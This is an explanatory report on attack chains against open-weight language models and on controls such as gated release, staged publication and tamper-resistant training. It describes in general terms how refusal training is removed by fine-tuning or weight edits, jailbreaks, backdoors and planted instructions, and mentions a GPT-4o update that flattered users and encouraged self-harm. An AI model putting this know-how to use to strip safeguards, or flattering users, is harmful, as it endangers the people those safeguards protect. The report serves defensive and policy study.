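# Attack Chains Against Open-Weight Language Models and the Controls That Interrupt Them

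## Open-weight models and how an attack is divided into stages

An open-weight language model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. The weights are the numbers that training produces, and they determine what the model does. Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are open-weight models. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers its developer controls, and users send it requests over the internet.

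The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that open weights let researchers examine a model from the inside and let organisations keep sensitive data on their own machines. People who want to do harm get the same freedom, and developers cannot recall the copies. According to the same report, the leading open-weight models were less than a year behind the closed ones at the start of 2026. To work out what an attacker could do with an open-weight model, and who could prevent it, security researchers divide an attack into stages. At each stage they look for a control, meaning any measure that blocks the stage, makes it harder or makes it visible.

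### How a model comes about and who handles it afterwards

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is called a weight. In pretraining, the first and most expensive phase, the developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little whenever the network makes a mistake. This goes on for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but does not yet behave like an assistant.

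Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller dataset. Developers use it to turn a base model into an assistant, and their customers use it to adapt the assistant to tasks such as legal drafting. Refusal training is fine-tuning that trains a model to decline harmful requests. The developer trains the model on examples of dangerous questions answered with refusals, or rewards the model for refusing. Like other fine-tuning, this changes some of the model's weights, and later fine-tuning can reverse those changes.

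Customising a released model typically takes much less knowledge and computing power than training a new one, according to the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, which expects the difference to keep growing. So a group that could never have built the model may well be able to change it. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal workings after release, by fine-tuning or any other means. Tamper resistance is the amount of effort tampering must take before a safeguard fails. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that defenders can only hope to make this sufficiently difficult.

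Refusal training is a model-level safeguard because its effects are stored in the weights and distributed with them. Most commercial products add system-level safeguards around the model, such as input and output filters, usage logs, and bans for abusive accounts. GPT-5, for example, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content filters. System-level safeguards work only while the operator keeps them on. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer is the operator, and Casper and colleagues describe turning such filters off as trivial.

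Most users get open-weight models through a model hub or an inference provider rather than directly from the developer. A model hub is a website that hosts and distributes model files; Hugging Face is the best known. An inference provider runs models on its own computers and sells access to them ("inference" means using a model after training). Its customers therefore use an open-weight model much as they would a closed one, through the provider's servers, and the provider can keep logs and close accounts.

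### Open-weight, open-source and closed

Most downloadable models are not open source, although people often call them that. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets users do largely what they like with it. Most developers of downloadable models publish the weights but not the training data or training code, and some add licence restrictions, as Meta does with Llama. People still disagree about which components a developer must publish for a model to count as open source.

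The difference matters for security because the weights alone reveal little about how a model was made. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can inspect billions of numbers and still not know what text the model was trained on. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports a warning that organisations should be cautious about models whose provenance they cannot fully examine. Provenance means evidence of where a model came from and what people have done to it since.

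A closed model is defined by the control its developer keeps after release. The developer "can update it, restrict it, or withdraw it", in the wording of the Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, and can see who uses it for what. Several arrangements fall between fully open and fully closed. Some developers let customers fine-tune a closed model through the developer's interface without handing over the weights. This blurs the line somewhat, because such fine-tuning can also override safeguards, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, concede in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. But the developer still holds the weights and can shut the service down.

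### The kill chain

The habit of dividing an attack into stages comes from military targeting. US doctrine broke the engagement of a target into six steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) and called the sequence a chain because a failure at any step interrupts the whole. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, carried the idea over to computer intrusions. They worked at the defence company Lockheed Martin, and their concern was the patient, well-funded groups that break into networks to steal secrets. Their "intrusion kill chain" has seven stages:

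1. Reconnaissance: the intruder researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: the intruder packages malicious code into something deliverable, often an ordinary-looking document.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, for instance as an email attachment.
4. Exploitation: a flaw in the software, or a mistake by a user, sets the code running.
5. Installation: the code establishes a lasting foothold.
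6. Command and control: the compromised machine connects back to the intruder.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder does what they came for, usually copying data out.

An intruder has to get through all seven stages, so "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary", as Hutchins and colleagues put it. They paired the stages with six kinds of defensive action: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. At the exploitation stage, for example, monitoring software on the machine can detect the malicious code, and a patch denies the attack by fixing the flaw it relies on.

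They also described one adversary's three attempts over seven months. In December the defenders blocked delivery, then examined the package and found an exploit they had no defence against. The adversary returned in March with the same exploit in new packaging and a new delivery route. This got past the December detections, but a mitigation at another stage still worked. By June the defenders had countermeasures at every stage from weaponization to command and control. Reuse favours the defender, because intruders reuse tools to avoid the cost of new ones, and each reuse gives the defender something to recognise.

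MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, also maintains ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of how intruders operate in ordinary computer networks. ATLAS sorts adversary behaviour into 16 tactics, which are goals such as gaining a first foothold or stealing data. Under these tactics it lists techniques, roughly 101 as of the May 2026 release according to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*. Fourteen of the tactics have a direct counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are "AI Model Access", which covers getting some level of access to a model, and "AI Attack Staging", which covers using that access to prepare an attack, for example by training a stand-in for the target model. Because ATLAS is a matrix, an adversary need not use every tactic or follow the order in which they are listed.

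Open weights change both of those tactics. The attacker has complete access to the model from the first day, without the work that gaining access to a closed model takes. Some of the preparation also happens offline, which MITRE notes makes it difficult to mitigate.

### When breaking one stage is enough

An attack chain is the sequence of stages an adversary must complete to reach a harmful result. Each stage may have several routes through it, and the adversary needs only one working route per stage. So a control breaks the chain only if it leaves no working route through a necessary stage.

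These conditions often hold for the intrusions that Hutchins and colleagues studied. The secrets are inside the defender's network, so the intruder has to enter it, and the later stages all take place on machines the defender owns and can watch. With an open-weight model, much of the chain runs on the adversary's own computers, and the adversary often has a second route. If a hub takes a model down, copies may remain elsewhere. An adversary who cannot remove a model's refusals may find a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around them) or download a copy that someone else has already modified.

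The same reasoning applies to the decision to publish a model at all. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If an equally capable model is already on the hubs, attackers can use that one instead, so the marginal risk of releasing the new one is small. A known weakness of this argument is that each release can look harmless next to the one before, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can add up to a large increase in total risk.

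### Two chains that are easy to confuse

In the misuse chain, the person running the model is the adversary, rather than someone who has been deceived, and uses it against other people. They obtain the weights, modify the model to remove its safeguards or add abilities, run it, and use the output to cause harm, for example through fraud or a cyberattack.

In the compromise chain, the adversary attacks a model that other people rely on. The adversary can tamper with the files before the victim downloads them. MITRE lists several forms of tampering: altered weights, malicious code in the model file, and, in an entry from July 2026, changes to the bundled instructions that assemble the text a model receives. Tampering may add a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, so the model passes ordinary tests. The adversary can also hijack the running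 application without changing the files, for instance by planting instructions in a web page or document that the model will read.

Most of ATLAS concerns the compromise chain, but one technique clearly belongs to the misuse chain. In this technique, adversaries obtain generative AI for their own operations by running an open model themselves, renting a hosted one, or getting a version with its restrictions already removed. MITRE rates the technique's maturity as "Realized", its highest level, above "Demonstrated" and "Feasible".

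The two chains are easy to confuse because tampering occurs in both and often involves the same fine-tuning, but they require different controls. A digital signature that proves a file is the developer's original protects a hospital from a doctored copy, but it does not stop a fraudster from using a copy he doctored himself. Refusal training hinders misuse and helps the victim of a backdoor only incidentally.

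The scale of harm in the misuse chain depends on how many adversaries get a working model and what they do with it, while in the compromise chain it depends on how many people build on the same files. Tse and colleagues warn that when a large share of applications is built on a few base models, one flaw can produce correlated failures across all of them, and no one can push a fix to every copy.

### Who can act

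After a model is released, its developer is one of several parties involved. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on an April 2024 workshop with the code-hosting company GitHub, distinguishes model providers (the developers), model adapters (who fine-tune), hosting services and application developers. It divides their measures into those that prevent misuse, those that detect it and those that respond to it. The table applies these roles to the two chains and adds people outside the chains who can act when harm is imminent.

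| Stage | Who can act | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: obtain the weights | Developer, model hub | Staged release (selected users first, the weights later if at all); gated downloads |
| Misuse: modify the model | Developer, before release; hub, afterwards | Filtered training data; tamper-resistant training; removal of harmful modified copies |
| Misuse: run the model | Inference provider, application developer | Usage monitoring; account bans |
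| Misuse: cause harm | Potential victims and the institutions around them | Screening of DNA orders; stronger logins; limits on the spread of abusive images |
| Compromise: tamper with files | Developer, adapter, hub, downloader | Signatures; documentation of changes; moderation; provenance checks |
| Compromise: hijack the application | Application developer and whoever deploys the application | Safeguards for the specific use; monitoring; incident reporting |

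An adversary who runs the model on their own hardware doesn't go through an inference provider or an application developer, so the table's "run" row may be empty in that case. The roles also overlap in practice. Partnership on AI observes that the value chain "is not linear": adapters are not always involved, steps repeat or run in parallel, and a hub that also runs models for its visitors can monitor use as an application developer can.

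### A worked example

The following numbers are illustrative. They measure nothing and serve only to show how the arithmetic behaves.

Take a misuse chain with four stages. The adversary obtains the weights with probability 1.0, since anyone can download them. They succeed in modifying the model with probability 0.9, in running it with probability 0.8, and in turning its output into real harm with probability 0.2. If the stages are independent, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product:

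1.0 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.144

If a new safeguard halves the adversary's chance of modifying the model, from 0.9 to 0.45, the product of the stage probabilities falls to 0.072. In the kill chain model, a control that halves the chance of success at any one stage halves the product.

Now suppose the adversary can also use a copy that someone else has already modified. Such a copy is available with probability 0.9, independently of whether the adversary's own attempt succeeds. The modification stage now fails only if both routes fail, so without the new safeguard it succeeds with probability 1 − (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99, and the total is 0.158. With the safeguard, the adversary's own attempt fails with probability 0.55, so the stage succeeds with probability 1 − (0.55 × 0.1) = 0.945, and the total is 0.151. The safeguard now reduces the risk by less than 5%, whereas it halved the risk when the adversary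 had only one route.

That result somewhat understates the safeguard's value. Whoever made the ready-modified copy started from the same weights and had to overcome the same protection. If the safeguard also halves the chance that such a copy exists, the stage succeeds with probability 1 − (0.55 × 0.55), or about 0.70, and the total falls to 0.112. A control's value therefore depends heavily on whether it acts on one route or several. For example, a change to the training data before release affects everyone downstream, while takedowns at a hub affect only the copies on that hub.

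### Why the stages are rarely independent

Multiplying the stages' success probabilities assumes that success at one stage doesn't change the probability of success at the next. Differences in attackers' skill are enough to break this assumption, since a team that can fine-tune a large model can probably run it as well. Tse and colleagues distinguish four levels of adversary: ordinary users with off-the-shelf tools, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources like a model developer's.

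If 1,000 adversaries have the success rates above and the stages are independent, 144 of them will cause harm. But if the 200 who can use a working model to cause harm are also the most skilled and get through every earlier stage, all 200 will. A control that halves the success rate at the modification stage cuts the number who pass it from 900 to 450. If those 450 include all 200, the control prevents no harm, even though it would look effective in any count of failed modifications.

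One adversary's success also helps others. Tse and colleagues point out that ordinary users do not have to modify a model themselves, because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and publish the result. For later users, the modification stage is then little more than a download.

Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chance of success. Hutchins and colleagues described adversaries who keep trying and adjust after each failure. Ten independent attempts at 0.144 each give a 79% chance of at least one success. Halving the chance per attempt to 0.072 lowers that only to 53%, and an adversary who learns from failure will do better than these figures, which assume independent attempts. Some evidence on persistence comes from a related setting. In tests summarised in the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers given ten attempts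 got past models' safeguards about half the time.

In Hutchins and colleagues' account, intruders who persisted helped the defenders, who learned something from every failed attempt. Much of that feedback disappears when an adversary experiments with downloaded weights. Defenders don't see the failed attempts at fine-tuning, so they don't improve their defences in response. Even if they did, the developer could not install the improvement in copies that have already been downloaded.

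Safeguards can also fail together. Security engineers layer several independent protections so that others remain when one fails, an approach called defence in depth. A closed model may have refusal training, an input filter, an output filter and a team that watches for abuse, and an attacker has to deal with each. Someone who downloads a model's weights and runs them at home avoids both filters and the monitoring team in a single step, leaving only the safeguards the developer built into the weights.

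## Obtaining the weights: staged release, gated downloads and copies that cannot be recalled

An attacker can avoid the filters and the monitoring team only after obtaining the weights, and at this stage the developer still decides who receives what. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes a continuum of options between fully closed and fully open models. Four points on this continuum cover most real releases.

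A developer can limit access to vetted partners, a few organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. It can offer hosted access, which lets anyone who registers or pays send requests to a model on the developer's servers. In a gated download, applicants accept conditions, and sometimes wait for approval, before receiving the model files. In an unrestricted download, anyone can get the files without applying.

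| Degree of access | What the developer can see | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted partners, on the developer's servers | Who the users are and what they ask | The model and its filters, at any time | All access |
| Hosted access | Accounts and requests | The model and its filters, at any time | Single accounts or the whole service |
| Gated download | Who applied, but not what they do afterwards | Only the files offered to later applicants | Future downloads |
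| Unrestricted download | Roughly how many downloads there were | Only the files offered to later visitors | Future downloads from the official page |

Control drops most between the second row and the third, where the weights leave the developer's servers. A partner programme can either keep the weights on those servers or give partners a copy. If partners get a copy, the programme is effectively a small gated download.

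Setting up a gate takes little work. A demonstration page on Hugging Face, *GLM-5.3 Cybersecurity Partnership Program*, recreates the application form that the Chinese developer Z.ai used for partners of its GLM-5.3 model. Visitors log in, read the conditions and apply, and a person reviews each request. The review can establish who applicants are, or at least who they claim to be, but it can't control what they do with the files after downloading them.

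### Why publication is final

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If that model had a fault, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version and asked everyone to switch.

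The UK AI Security Institute sees some use in two measures taken after a harmful model has been released. Halting downloads slows its spread, and releasing a safer replacement makes it obsolete sooner. The replacement mostly helps honest users, though, because someone who values the old model for its missing safeguards has no reason to upgrade.

### The leak of the first LLaMA

The best-known test of a gated download is the release of Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights, case by case, to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted the files on the message board 4chan as a torrent. Torrents have no central server to shut down, because everyone who downloads the files also passes pieces of them to others. Meta had some copies taken down and continued to approve researchers. By mid-March,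 a programmer had published software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop.

One dishonest recipient was enough to defeat Meta's access controls, and it's hard to see how they could have held, since a single leak makes the files available to everyone, including the applicants Meta turned down. A leak also becomes more likely as more people receive the files. If, for illustration, each approved applicant independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be about 1% with ten recipients and 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, with a thousand.

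A gate with few recipients therefore offers different protection from one with thousands, even if the form and licence are identical. Individually marked copies might deter some leakers by making them traceable, although the UK AI Security Institute cautions that people can get around such marks with some effort. Meta largely gave up on strict gating in July 2023, when it released Llama 2 for commercial use behind little more than a form.

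### Half-way forms

Engineers have proposed several ways to distribute a model without giving users a complete, usable set of weights. In split deployment, the user runs part of the network and the developer keeps the remaining layers on a server, so neither part works alone. In hardware locking, the developer encrypts the files, and only a protected area of an approved chip, known as an enclave, can decrypt and run them. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers, so the weights would stay encrypted even while the model runs.

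Split deployment is slow. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and in the simplest design each token requires a round trip to the developer's server. If the round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the user gets at most 20 tokens a second. GLM-5.3 produces about 90 a second as an ordinary hosted model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The developer also has to run the server for as long as anybody uses the model. An attacker who holds most of the layers may also be able to train substitutes for the missing ones.

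Hardware locking requires every user to have suitable chips and someone to administer the keys. The lock must also hold against attackers who own the chip, can open it up and have unlimited time. If one of them extracts the weights and shares them, the copies cannot be recalled, as happened when LLaMA leaked. Homomorphic encryption avoids that problem, but for large models it has been orders of magnitude slower than ordinary computation.

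In *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, De Gregorio (2025) treats locked layers and gated functions as directions for research. He would like models to have open core weights but require identity checks for access to the components most useful for cyberattacks, and he admits that this is technically challenging. These schemes also face a commercial obstacle, because users choose open weights so they can inspect them, retrain them and work offline, and each scheme takes some of that away. A developer willing to give up those benefits can usually get the same protection more easily by hosting the model.

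### GLM-5.3: two weeks in August

Z.ai staggered its release of GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on Friday 14 August 2026, it said it would withhold the weights from the public for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes this ability to post-training and adds that it "developed faster than we expected". By Z.ai's own measurements, the model matched the best American models at finding flaws but was clearly behind them at exploiting them.

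Z.ai said it would use the wait to harden the model, limiting its capacity for attack as far as possible while keeping its value for defence, according to *智谱发布 GLM-5.3* on the Chinese news site DoNews (杨, 2026).

Only the weights came later. Subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could use the hosted model from the first day, and the developer API opened on 19 August, according to 钛媒体's *更强的GLM-5.3，为什么没有刷屏？*. Z.ai ran a "trusted access" programme for the most sensitive cybersecurity functions, which KrASIA says was open at first to selected partners and verified users. Axios adds that the security partners worked in controlled environments. If those environments were servers that Z.ai controlled, a dishonest partner had no files to leak, and the programme was safer than Meta's in that respect.

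Accounts differ on when the weights came out. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced them on the evening of 28 August, exactly two weeks after the launch. *GLM-5.3*, a review by the Italian technology company noze, dates them to 25 August, three days ahead of schedule. Both may be right if Z.ai uploaded the files before it announced them. The delay did not apply to the smaller GLM-5.3 Flash, whose weights were already out when *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* appeared, before those of the full model. The article gives no cyber scores for Flash, so it is hard to judge how much its earlier release reduced the delay's effect.

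By 2 September, noze counted 94,403 downloads of the full model and 441,348 of Flash. Other people had already published compressed copies that need less memory, and one set had been downloaded 74,544 times. The model card later showed 410,074 downloads of the full model within a month, 37 compressed versions and three fine-tuned ones. These counters record transfers rather than people, and some transfers will be automated, but within days the model could no longer be recalled.

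### What Z.ai tested, and who decided

Z.ai said it spent the two-week interval on comprehensive safety evaluation, which DeepLearning.AI reports it carried out with vetted security partners. Little else about the evaluation is public. The model card describes the capability benchmarks in detail, including the time limits and the websites the model could reach, but contains no results from the safety evaluation. Z.ai does not seem to have published them elsewhere.

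Outsiders cannot tell whether Z.ai's partners audited the model with full access or only sent prompts to the hosted version. The UK AI Security Institute considers it crucial, before any open-weight release, to measure what a model can do after someone has fine-tuned it for harm. Its researchers rank full-access audits and careful selection of training data as the two most important techniques they know of. Two weeks is enough time for a basic full-access audit.

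A better documented exercise took place before the launch. 吕 (2026), in *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, reports that after GLM-5.2 came out in June, Z.ai worked with more than ten security teams, including Tsinghua University and Tencent's Xuanwu lab, to search real software for flaws. They found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects and began reporting them to China's national vulnerability databases. The work helped defenders, but because it examined other people's code, it provides no evidence about how GLM-5.3 would behave if an attacker used it.

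ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) lists three layers of hardening: systems that screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. The first two run on Z.ai's servers and don't come with the weights. Only the third is part of the weights, and CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host a model themselves can circumvent that as well. A month after the release of GLM-5.3, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work at Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques usually defeated the new model's safeguards too.

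Z.ai appears to have decided alone to publish the weights. In a statement carried by IT之家, the company says "we" added the two weeks, and the coverage mentions no regulator or outside evaluator with the power to stop the release. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights were released.

A researcher at Concordia AI told reporters they knew of no Chinese lab that had publicly justified a delayed release on safety grounds before, and took this one as a sign that risk management in China was maturing. The historical claim is probably right, but the praise counts for less because Concordia AI and Z.ai work together. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse et al., 2026) has authors from both.

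Z.ai kept one control over the model after publication. The licence lets people use, change and sell the model largely as they like, but a company whose group revenue exceeds 10 billion dollars in any twelve months must pass a security review by Z.ai before selling access to it as a service. noze points out that Z.ai alone decides what the review involves, and that for everyone below the threshold the licence works like MIT, one of the most permissive software licences. The clause therefore applies to the largest cloud companies, which already have security departments, but not to small inference providers or people running the model at home.

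Licence terms may be hard to enforce even against users they apply to. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight models despite an explicit prohibition in Meta's licence.

### Is a short delay a control?

Delaying a release blocks a stage of the attack chain for as long as the delay lasts, since nobody can fine-tune weights they don't have. Casper and colleagues include staged deployment among their technical safeguards because it lets developers give partial access first, watch for unexpected uses, and revise both the safeguards and the release plan while they still can.

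That argument depends on the plan being open to change. Z.ai announced the publication date before the evaluation took place, then met it or beat it by three days. A terrible result might have stopped the release, but Z.ai didn't name any result that would have, and a set deadline puts pressure on evaluators to finish rather than object. The delay would have been a much stronger control if Z.ai had said beforehand which findings would keep the weights private.

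The delay is easier to justify as a head start for defenders, who can use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers can run it without supervision. Anthropic had tried a longer head start in April 2026, when it gave its Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues, who treat GLM-5.3 as the end of that head start. By that measure, it lasted between four and five months.

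How many systems two weeks can protect depends on how fast people install fixes. If defenders find every flaw on the first day, and half of the machines still exposed get the fix every 30 days, 72% of the machines are still vulnerable after 14 days and about 3% after 150 days. The 30-day figure is made up for this example, and some equipment is almost never updated. But at roughly normal patching speeds, two weeks protects only a minority of systems.

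DeepLearning.AI's article contrasts Z.ai's temporary guardrails with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page when he warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Permanent restrictions can also hinder defenders. Axios reports that when Hugging Face investigated a breach involving OpenAI's models, the guardrails of the leading American models hindered its work, and the company used GLM-5.2 instead.

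Some evidence also suggests that the alarm was exaggerated. In July 2026 the American and British AI institutes tested Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, on 41 exploitation tasks. It never reached the most severe outcome, which was running code of its choice on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average. If open models are that far behind, a long embargo mostly makes defenders wait. But GLM-5.3 scored well above Kimi K3 on the same benchmark in Z.ai's tests, so the July results may already have been out of date as a guide to open models by August.

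Public evidence suggests that the GLM-5.3 delay mainly provided a short head start. The delay was worthwhile because it had little downside and gave Z.ai a last chance to change the weights.

### What the law requires

No law required Z.ai to wait two weeks. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to regulating such a decision. It applies to any model that a developer makes available in the EU, and De Gregorio counts an upload to Hugging Face as making the model available there, wherever the developer is based.

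The EU AI Act exempts developers who release models under a free and open-source licence from most of its duties for general-purpose models, such as writing technical documentation for regulators. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, even if the weights are public.

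De Gregorio objects that several of these duties assume control that developers give up when they publish a model's weights. Protection against theft is pointless for files that anyone may download, and no developer can monitor what happens on other people's computers. The final version of the Commission's code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, partly addresses this problem. Under the July 2025 code, as Özcan and colleagues describe it, developers of open models should concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and telling the people who build on the model about its risks.

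De Gregorio also complained that the meaning of "open source" in the Act was unclear. Llama and DeepSeek's models would lose the exemption on a strict reading, which requires publication of the training data, while a loose reading might let dangerous models escape scrutiny. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines settled much of this. They do not require publication of the training data, but they exclude licences that restrict use, for example to research or to services below a certain number of users. GLM-5.3 could well lose the exemption because of Z.ai's revenue clause, although the guidelines allow some proportionate safety conditions.

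Under the same guidelines, anyone who significantly modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties for the modification only. The Commission's rough test of significance is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. If the original figure is unknown and the model poses systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

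Hardly any fine-tuning comes near that threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each parameter in use, and GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion of its 753 billion parameters at a time. Fine-tuning it on ten million tokens would therefore take about 6 × 40 billion × 10 million = 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of the threshold. Under the compute test, a hospital that adapts a model to its records is therefore not a provider, which is appropriate because it should not have to answer for the whole model. But someone who strips out the safeguards and publishes the result is not a provider either, because that also takes little computing power. Other laws may still apply to that person.

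The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026, the month GLM-5.3 came out.

The United States had no enforceable federal rules for open-weight models in July 2025, when Özcan and colleagues surveyed the field. President Trump had rescinded his predecessor's order on safety standards and reporting, and a White House adviser had spoken in favour of American leadership in open models. A year later, Axios wrote in its coverage of GLM-5.3 that the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they caught up with closed ones. At state level, California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. It applies to both open and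 closed models and does not forbid releasing either. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, would have held developers to a standard of "reasonable care". De Gregorio thinks such standards implicitly favour closed models, because open-weight developers cannot see or control what others do with their models.

China's main regulation, the 2023 interim measures on generative AI, covers both open and closed models, but Özcan and colleagues found that it mostly concerns content, intellectual property and users' rights. It regulates services offered to the public, so it applies more clearly to Z.ai's hosted version than to downloadable weights. In July 2026, a month before GLM-5.3, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts were warning that Beijing might soon shift its approach because Chinese open-weight models were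 closing in on the frontier so quickly.

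## Safeguards trained into the model and how well they survive modification

After publishing a model's weights, developers have to rely on the safeguards they trained into the model, such as GLM-5.3's training to reject malicious tasks. The value of such training depends on how much effort it takes to undo.

### Refusing and being unable

A model can fail to give a useful answer to a harmful request because it declines to use an ability it has, or because it lacks the ability. The difference matters once somebody modifies the model. An attacker can remove a refusal by changing only how the model responds, but to fill a real gap in its knowledge, they have to find the missing material, teach it to the model and check that the model learned it correctly.

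Refusal training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests without removing the knowledge needed to answer them. During pretraining, a model learns chemistry from a huge number of texts, and the weights that help it answer a homework question also help it answer a dangerous one. Refusal training uses comparatively few examples, and a small change to the weights is usually enough to make the model recognise and refuse that type of request. Nothing in the process rewards the model for forgetting chemistry. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards.

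*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic altered the weights of a copy of GLM-5.3, reducing its refusal rate on clearly harmful requests from more than 90% to between 2 and 12%. The altered copy did no worse on science questions, so the change evidently removed refusals without removing the model's general knowledge. But those questions are a rough proxy for dangerous skills, and a model that has stopped refusing can still give bad answers.

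A commercial chatbot may also give an unhelpful answer because of the operator's filters, which are separate from the model. These are typically classifiers, smaller programs trained to recognise dangerous content. One checks the request before it reaches the main model, and another may check the answer before the user sees it. Casper and colleagues think it is useful to publish such filters alongside open models, presumably because honest operators will install them.

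| Why there is no useful answer | Where the protection is | What remains when a user hosts the model | What an attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter blocks the exchange | On the operator's servers | Nothing, unless the user installs a filter | Leave the filter out |
| The model refuses | In the weights | All of it, until someone changes the weights | Find a jailbreak or tamper with the model |
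| The model lacks the ability | Nowhere: the knowledge is absent from the weights | All of it, until someone supplies the knowledge | Obtain the knowledge and train the model on it |

### Kinds of tampering

Most tampering changes the weights. An attacker can fine-tune the model on harmful material or edit the weights directly. Other methods leave the weights unchanged and alter the model's activations, the intermediate numbers each layer passes to the next, while it runs. Only someone running the model can do this.

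A company that fine-tunes a model on harmless data for its own business may also weaken the model's refusals without intending to or noticing, because the new training shifts weights that the refusals depended on. This puts the company's own customers at risk.

A developer that fine-tunes models for customers on its own computers can screen the customer's data, constrain the training or repair the model afterwards. When other people download the weights and do the fine-tuning themselves, only the defences that the developer built in before release still apply, so *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on those.

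### How tamper-resistant training works

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) proposed one of the best-known defences of this type, called TAR, in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Ordinary refusal training adjusts the weights until the model refuses. TAR adjusts them until the model would still refuse after somebody had tried to train the refusals away. It does this by rehearsing the attack during training:

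1. The developer starts with a model that already has a safeguard, such as refusal training.
2. The developer copies the weights and runs a simulated attack on the copy, usually a short spell of harmful fine-tuning.
3. A test measures how much of the safeguard the attacked copy has kept.
4. The training algorithm estimates how the original weights should have differed for the safeguard to survive better.
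5. A second test measures how well the original, which nobody has attacked, performs on ordinary tasks.
6. The algorithm adjusts the original weights to improve both results. The developer discards the copy and begins again with another simulated attack.

The fourth step is the difficult one because an exact calculation would have to trace the effect of each starting weight through every step of the attack, which takes far too much memory and time for a large model. Tamirisa and colleagues approximate it by working out which change would improve the attacked copy and applying that change to the original. Even with this approximation, if a simulated attack lasts 50 steps, each update to the model takes at least 50 times as much computation as a step of ordinary fine-tuning.

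In slightly simplified notation, the objective is to find the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

The terms have the following meanings:

- θ (theta) stands for all the weights of the model that the developer will release.
- attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attack has changed them.
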